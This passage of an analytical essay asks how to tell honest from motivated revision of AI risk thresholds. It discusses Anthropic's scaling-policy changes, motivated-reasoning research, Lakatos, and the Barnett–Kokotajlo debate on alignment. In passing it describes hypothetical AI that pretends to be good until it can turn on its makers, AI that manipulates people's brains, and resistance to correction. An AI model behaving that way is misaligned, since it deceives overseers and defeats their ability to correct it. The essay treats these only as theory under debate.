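Someone at Anthropic defended version 3.0 on the day of its release, in a personal forum post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The author expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The author thought it had been easy to get the mistaken impression that the company was binding itself.

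The warning was much narrower in 2023. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be small, but that it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the exception became a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. By February 2026 the company had withdrawn the unconditional promise, although it did not yet think that any such situation had arisen. Careful readers of the 2023 text could have known that the policy might change, but hardly that ordinary competition would be reason enough.

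A better argument for movable thresholds is that nobody can write good ones years in advance. The two-to-eight-hour test was a guess about a technology that hardly existed, and a company that kept to it might have spent its effort on the wrong safeguards. Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the 2024 policy as vague, came to accept much of this argument. He wrote that he wished strong, specific promises were best, but that nobody knows which safeguards will matter most, so a company that committed to specific ones would waste resources. He preferred promises about how a company will make decisions, and thought that strong versions of these require outside auditors.

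Critics reply that a policy without fixed thresholds depends too much on the people applying it. Stein-Perlman used what he called the LeCun test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated. A policy passes if it would be enough even at a company whose leaders share LeCun's opinion. In Stein-Perlman's view, Anthropic's 2024 policy failed partly because decisions depended on little more than the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If the same people can rewrite a threshold when a model gets near it, outsiders learn little from hearing that no model has crossed it.

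Anthropic has since met part of this objection. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. METR's criticism of the February report shows that a reviewer can be blunt in public. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust, so a reviewer can object to a new threshold but can't block it.

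In version 3, Anthropic promises to try not to make its safety goals, such as better security research, less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" them. It makes no similar promise about moving a threshold because a model is about to cross it.

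## How to tell motivated revision from honest revision

In February 2026 Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research, lightened the duties attached to it, and published its reasons. The published record doesn't show whether those reasons led the company to make the change, or whether it wanted the change first and then looked for reasons. The same is true of most of the revisions described so far. Social scientists have struggled for decades to tell these cases apart, mainly while trying to show that voters reason badly about politics.

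### Two researchers with the same opinion

Suppose Ann and Ben, both AI researchers, are considering the claim that AI coding poses no urgent danger. Ann has studied what slows AI research down and honestly thinks the claim is 80% likely. Ben's evidence supports only 50%, but he would love the claim to be true. The political scientist Andrew Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives a formula for wishes like Ben's. When there are only two possibilities, it comes to

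belief = *qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*),

where *q* is the probability that the evidence supports and *k* is how strongly the person prefers the claim to its opposite. Somebody who doesn't care has a *k* of 1. If Ben's is 4, he believes the claim with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%, just as Ann does.

Now both read a report that is half as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so she is 67% confident. Ben's evidence now supports odds of only 1 to 2, but his wish multiplies them by 4, so he is also 67% confident. They will keep agreeing whatever they read next, because a wish and a prior belief both just multiply the odds.

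Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves this for a class of cases. Any reasoner with wishes of this kind has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an honest reasoner who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. So a critic can't show that Ben's reasoning is motivated by watching how he reacts to news, and Ben's friends can't clear him by showing that a reasonable person could have reached his view.

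But Ben's wish might change. If his employer promised to halt its work whenever the claim looked false, his *k* might rise from 4 to 8, and his belief from 67% back to 80%, without any new evidence. Ann's belief would not change. A revision is therefore more suspicious when it follows a change in incentives than when it follows a change in evidence.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe the same obstacle in research on climate opinion. One sceptic dismisses a scientific report because he wants to remain a sceptic, while another dismisses it because he distrusts the scientists, and both end up with the same opinion. Even someone whose opinion moves in the opposite direction from a message may be reasoning carefully, if he thinks the speaker knows the truth and has interests opposed to his own. Druckman and McGrath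 conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. They think the difference matters because the distrustful sceptic needs evidence he finds credible, while the other needs a different motive.

Experiments don't automatically distinguish motivated revision from honest revision. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile party. Either change can affect more than what the participant wants to believe. For example, an unwelcome conclusion may also conflict with what the participant already had good reason to believe.

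Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses a better design, built on messages that give an honest reasoner no information about whether their source is truthful. Participants first estimate a figure, choosing a number that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them that the true figure is higher or lower than their estimate. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message is a reason to trust the source more. But participants tended to trust the messages that supported what they wanted to believe. Somebody could run the same experiment on AI researchers, using a measurement that a company hadn't yet published.

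Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people learned things. An honest reasoner should reach the same conclusion whichever of two facts comes first. In their first study, participants learned which party's supporters tended to back a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it, by about 7% when they learned their side after reading the information and nearly 12% when they learned it before.

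Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. The same would apply to almost everyone in this history, since concerned researchers, their critics and AI companies have all argued in public for years. But the study's participants were online volunteers assigned positions at random, and people who choose their own side may have chosen it for good reasons.

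The same difficulty arises with AI systems that analyse data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's conclusion alone often doesn't show whether Bayesian or motivated reasoning produced it, so one has to examine the intermediate steps. For people, the nearest equivalent to those steps is a dated record of what they said.

### Lakatos on saving a theory

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when scientists may change a theory to save it from awkward facts. He thought that they do this all the time and are often right to. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. An adjustment is *progressive* if the new version makes predictions that the old one didn't and some of them come true. It is *degenerating*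 if it only accommodates the fact that caused the trouble.

In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position he predicted. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial country. When it came in Russia, they explained why, but in his view their explanation led to no new predictions.

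The distinction also applies to bars for intelligence or alarm, because they rest on theories too. Sakaguchi and colleagues' explanation of how language models had passed the pronoun puzzles was progressive, because it implied that scores would drop on their filtered puzzles, and they did. Someone who said only that the models lacked *real* common sense had predicted nothing. Similarly, a researcher who stops treating AI coding as an alarm because human judgement still limits research is committed to predicting that progress won't speed up much while people still do the judging. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is evidence against that prediction. She made a bad prediction, but she is in a better position than a researcher who explained the quiet year without making any.

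Lakatos accepted that a degenerating research programme can recover, so his standard can rarely be used to reject one immediately. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard doesn't rule anything out.

More importantly for the question of motives, Lakatos was judging theories, not people. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit. The planet didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy. Le Verrier was presumably just as attached to Newton's theory both times, but only the first revision was progressive. So we can't tell from the quality of a revision whether its author badly wanted to save the theory.

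### Five tests

The public record can still make one account more likely than the other. Five things are worth checking.

One test is whether the stricter bar was on record before a machine met the old one. Researchers can hardly have set a standard to dismiss a result that did not yet exist. According to Little and Nunnari, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) found that people changed their beliefs less in response to a fact than to the same information presented as a hypothetical, particularly when the information was unwelcome. So what a researcher said AI coding *would* mean is probably a better guide than what she says now that it exists. This test is less useful when everyone can see the milestone coming, and it is unfair to people who could only have found the flaw in a proxy by watching a machine exploit it.

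Another test is whether the change runs against the author's interest. In Little's formula, a wish always pushes belief towards the pleasant conclusion, so it can't explain a move in the other direction. But it is hard to know which conclusion someone finds pleasant. A researcher may own shares that would gain from calm and have a reputation that would gain from alarm. The test works best where one interest is large and obvious, as when a company rewrites a threshold that triggers one of its own duties.

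Another test is whether the researcher also became less confident in the belief that the old sign supported. Suppose she thought there was a 30% chance of runaway self-improvement within five years, and raised this to 60% because AI was about to write code. If she now says that AI coding tells us little, she should go back towards 30% or point to other evidence.

Sceptics have the same obligation, because a machine's failure to meet a bar counts in their favour until it succeeds. When Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, he mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. Someone who treats bad chess as evidence against thinking machines can't dismiss good chess as irrelevant. Dreyfus could answer that he was only correcting researchers' boasts, but then the ten-year-old's win was never evidence about whether machines can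 think.

The new bar should also be specific enough that people can tell when a machine meets it. Tesler's theorem describes a bar that no machine can meet. A bar for alarm also has to be one that people can recognise a machine crossing while there is still time to act, and Good's ultraintelligent machine fails that condition.

Finally, check whether the author also lowers bars when the evidence calls for it. Someone who follows the evidence should sometimes have to move a bar in the direction she doesn't want. If she can predict that her next revision will be upward, she should make it now. Someone whose revisions were equally likely to go up or down would make five in the same direction only one time in sixteen.

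Critics can keep raising the bar for honest reasons because, as Yudkowsky points out, machines first achieve the feats whose difficulty people most overestimated. But this explanation gets weaker each time a critic uses it, since after chess, Go and pronoun puzzles he ought to allow for the effect when he picks his next bar.

| Who | Stricter bar on record first? | Change against interest? | Old belief lost credence? | Can people tell when the new bar is met? | Lowers bars too? |
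|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess sceptics | Dreyfus: yes. Hofstadter: no | Open | Hofstadter: yes, about chess. Dreyfus: open | Hofstadter named no new bar | Open |
| Critics of the Turing test | Yes, since Gunderson in 1964 | Open | Open | Yes for the pronoun puzzles, which machines then passed | No sign of it |
| Good | No revision | No revision | No revision | Yes, but too late to help | No revision |
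| Yudkowsky | No revision | No revision | Open, for his 2008 forecast of a fizzle or a very fast take-off | Named no bar | No revision |
| Researchers Tegmark described | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| AI Futures Project | Yes: in 2025 it already put research judgement after coding | Open | Dropped no sign | Yes: coding tasks that take a person a year | Yes, twice |
| Anthropic, on dropping its entry-level test | Partly: it had used the doubling of progress since 2024, but as an additional condition | No: the duties became lighter | Open: it called its thresholds ambiguous, not poor signs | Yes: it says it has met the new one | Once, in April 2026, and it reversed much of that in July |

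The row for Tegmark's researchers is empty because he named none of them. The rows for Good and Yudkowsky don't count in their favor, because someone who never revises a bar can't fail most of these tests. Yudkowsky's open cell does matter, because the state of AI research in 2026 should have made him at least a little less confident in his 2008 forecast.

The AI Futures Project does well, but an earlier date may be convenient for a group that warns about AI. A better check on its honesty would be a case where it moved a milestone to a later date because the evidence required it.

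Anthropic does worst on self-interest. It has raised its threshold three times since 2023 and lowered it once, but four changes are too few to show a bias, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 5 times in 16. In its favour, it met its new threshold nine months after adopting it and told investors so, whereas a company trying to escape a threshold would normally choose one it didn't expect to reach. But it had already reduced the duties that crossing the threshold would trigger, and that change is more suspicious than the new threshold.

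### The accusation that researchers change their arguments to stay alarmed

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that no good news ever calms concerned researchers. Matthew Barnett made it in online discussions after GPT-4 came out. He said that around 2015 many people had argued that it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. In his view, chatbots were now weak general AIs that did follow them, so those people should have become noticeably more hopeful. They replied that he had misunderstood them. They said they had never doubted that an AI would *understand* human values, and that the hard part was getting it to *care*. Barnett answered that chatbots not only understand what people want but also do it.

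Barnett supported this with a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots. A robot rewarded only for cleaning has no reason to avoid breaking a vase, and it is hard to list everything it should leave alone. Barnett imagined that between 2024 and 2029 somebody builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks nothing and lets people switch it off. He argued that, on a natural reading of the post, this would solve a substantial part of the problem. He expected a large share of users on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate happens, to say that nobody had thought that part was hard. He thought some such denials bordered on "gaslighting", though he accepted that not everyone was doing this.

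Kokotajlo answered that the stricter bar had been on record for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described AI systems that become safer as they become smarter, until one is strong enough to turn on its makers. Barnett objected that Bostrom's AI was only pretending to be good, and that today's chatbots plainly weren't pretending. Kokotajlo pointed out that Bostrom also allowed for an AI that sincerely tries to please its makers until it discovers a better way to please them, such as putting electrodes in their brains. He added that chatbots hardly pursue long-term goals, so they weren't the kind of system that he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about.

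Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, pointed out that he had repeatedly written between 2014 and 2020 that AI would be good at predicting what people approve of long before it was catastrophically dangerous. His main fears were AI whose proposals people couldn't evaluate and AI that deceived them. He also listed his mistakes, such as expecting that training AI by trial and error on long tasks would matter more than it had by then. He shared some of Barnett's frustration because he thought Yudkowsky hadn't really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what Yudkowsky's own writing would have led people to expect. Barnett conceded that he had generalized too much about the field.

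Shah's reply is the most relevant to the tests. He said that when he entered the field in 2017, he thought the problem was writing down the right goal for an AI. He called that view clearly wrong and said he had largely changed his mind by the middle of 2019. He also warned against reading too much into posts and papers aimed at machine-learning researchers, because authors wanted to get past reviewers who didn't take general AI seriously and so left out their real reasons. If so, even a dated public statement can misrepresent what its author believed at the time, and someone could honestly say "I never thought that was the hard part" despite having published a paper that suggests otherwise.

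On dates, the replies are quite good for Bostrom and Christiano, and Barnett's complaint is strongest against people who can't produce a similar text. On credence, Kokotajlo said that he had repeatedly become more hopeful about the technical problem, and that chatbots accounted for less than half of that change. He had also become more pessimistic about whether companies and governments would cooperate, and still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. He had revised his views in both directions, but remained about as alarmed as before.

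The replies are weakest on whether any evidence could meet the new bar in time. Barnett predicted that AI would become much more able to pursue goals over the next few years while staying roughly as *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could test this before it was too late, and suspected not. He may be right, but if a theory makes the same predictions as its rival until the catastrophe, nothing that happens before then can support it over the rival. Barnett's forecast was easier to prove wrong, and the attack on Hugging Face has since counted somewhat against it. One would hardly expect such an attack from systems that do what people want and almost nothing else, though it isn't the same as resisting correction.

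Concerned researchers are accused of no longer treating AI coding as a danger sign and of explaining away well-behaved chatbots. In their simplest forms these accusations conflict, because a wish to be alarmed would explain only the second and a wish to be calm only the first. A wish to protect a theory, which Tetlock found in political experts, could explain both if the theory is that the danger always begins at the next stage. On that theory, neither harmless AI coding nor polite chatbots prove anything. The way to check for this motive is to ask what would count against the theory before the next stage arrives. Kokotajlo's answer to Barnett suggests that some concerned researchers would struggle to say.

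### What the tests can't show about one person

Someone with bad motives can pass these tests if they know what the tests are. For example, a person who never wants to be alarmed could announce an extremely demanding bar early and keep to it. An honest person can also fail, because she noticed the flaw in her proxy only after a machine exposed it and because the correct conclusion happened to be one she wanted.

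Suppose, for illustration, that an honest reviser passes each of the five tests 80% of the time and a motivated one 50%. If the tests were independent, an observer who began with even odds should be 1.6⁵ / (1.6⁵ + 1), or about 91%, sure that somebody who passed all five was honest. But the tests overlap, because a person who keeps careful public records will do well on several of them whatever her motives. If all five measured only that habit, five passes would count as one, and the observer should be about 62% sure.

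A revision may also have more than one cause. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its result. Beliefs and wishes both biased their judgements. A researcher who raises her bar for alarm may likewise have both a good argument and a wish to believe it, and she may not know which influenced her more.

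Hutmacher and colleagues also describe two views of unbiased reasoning. On one, it is rational to examine an unwelcome study more critically, because a study that contradicts everything you know is more likely to have a flaw. On the other, people should judge a study's quality by the same standard whether or not they like its result. They regard the choice between these views as a question about norms, which experiments can't answer. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about a researcher's revision and still disagree about whether she was biased.

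The tests also apply only to changes of mind. On the first view, relying on an old belief is reasonable only if the person acquired it reasonably, and hardly anyone publishes a record of how they acquired their beliefs. A researcher could revise her bar flawlessly for ten years and still have started from a level of alarm, or of calm, that she picked up from her colleagues.
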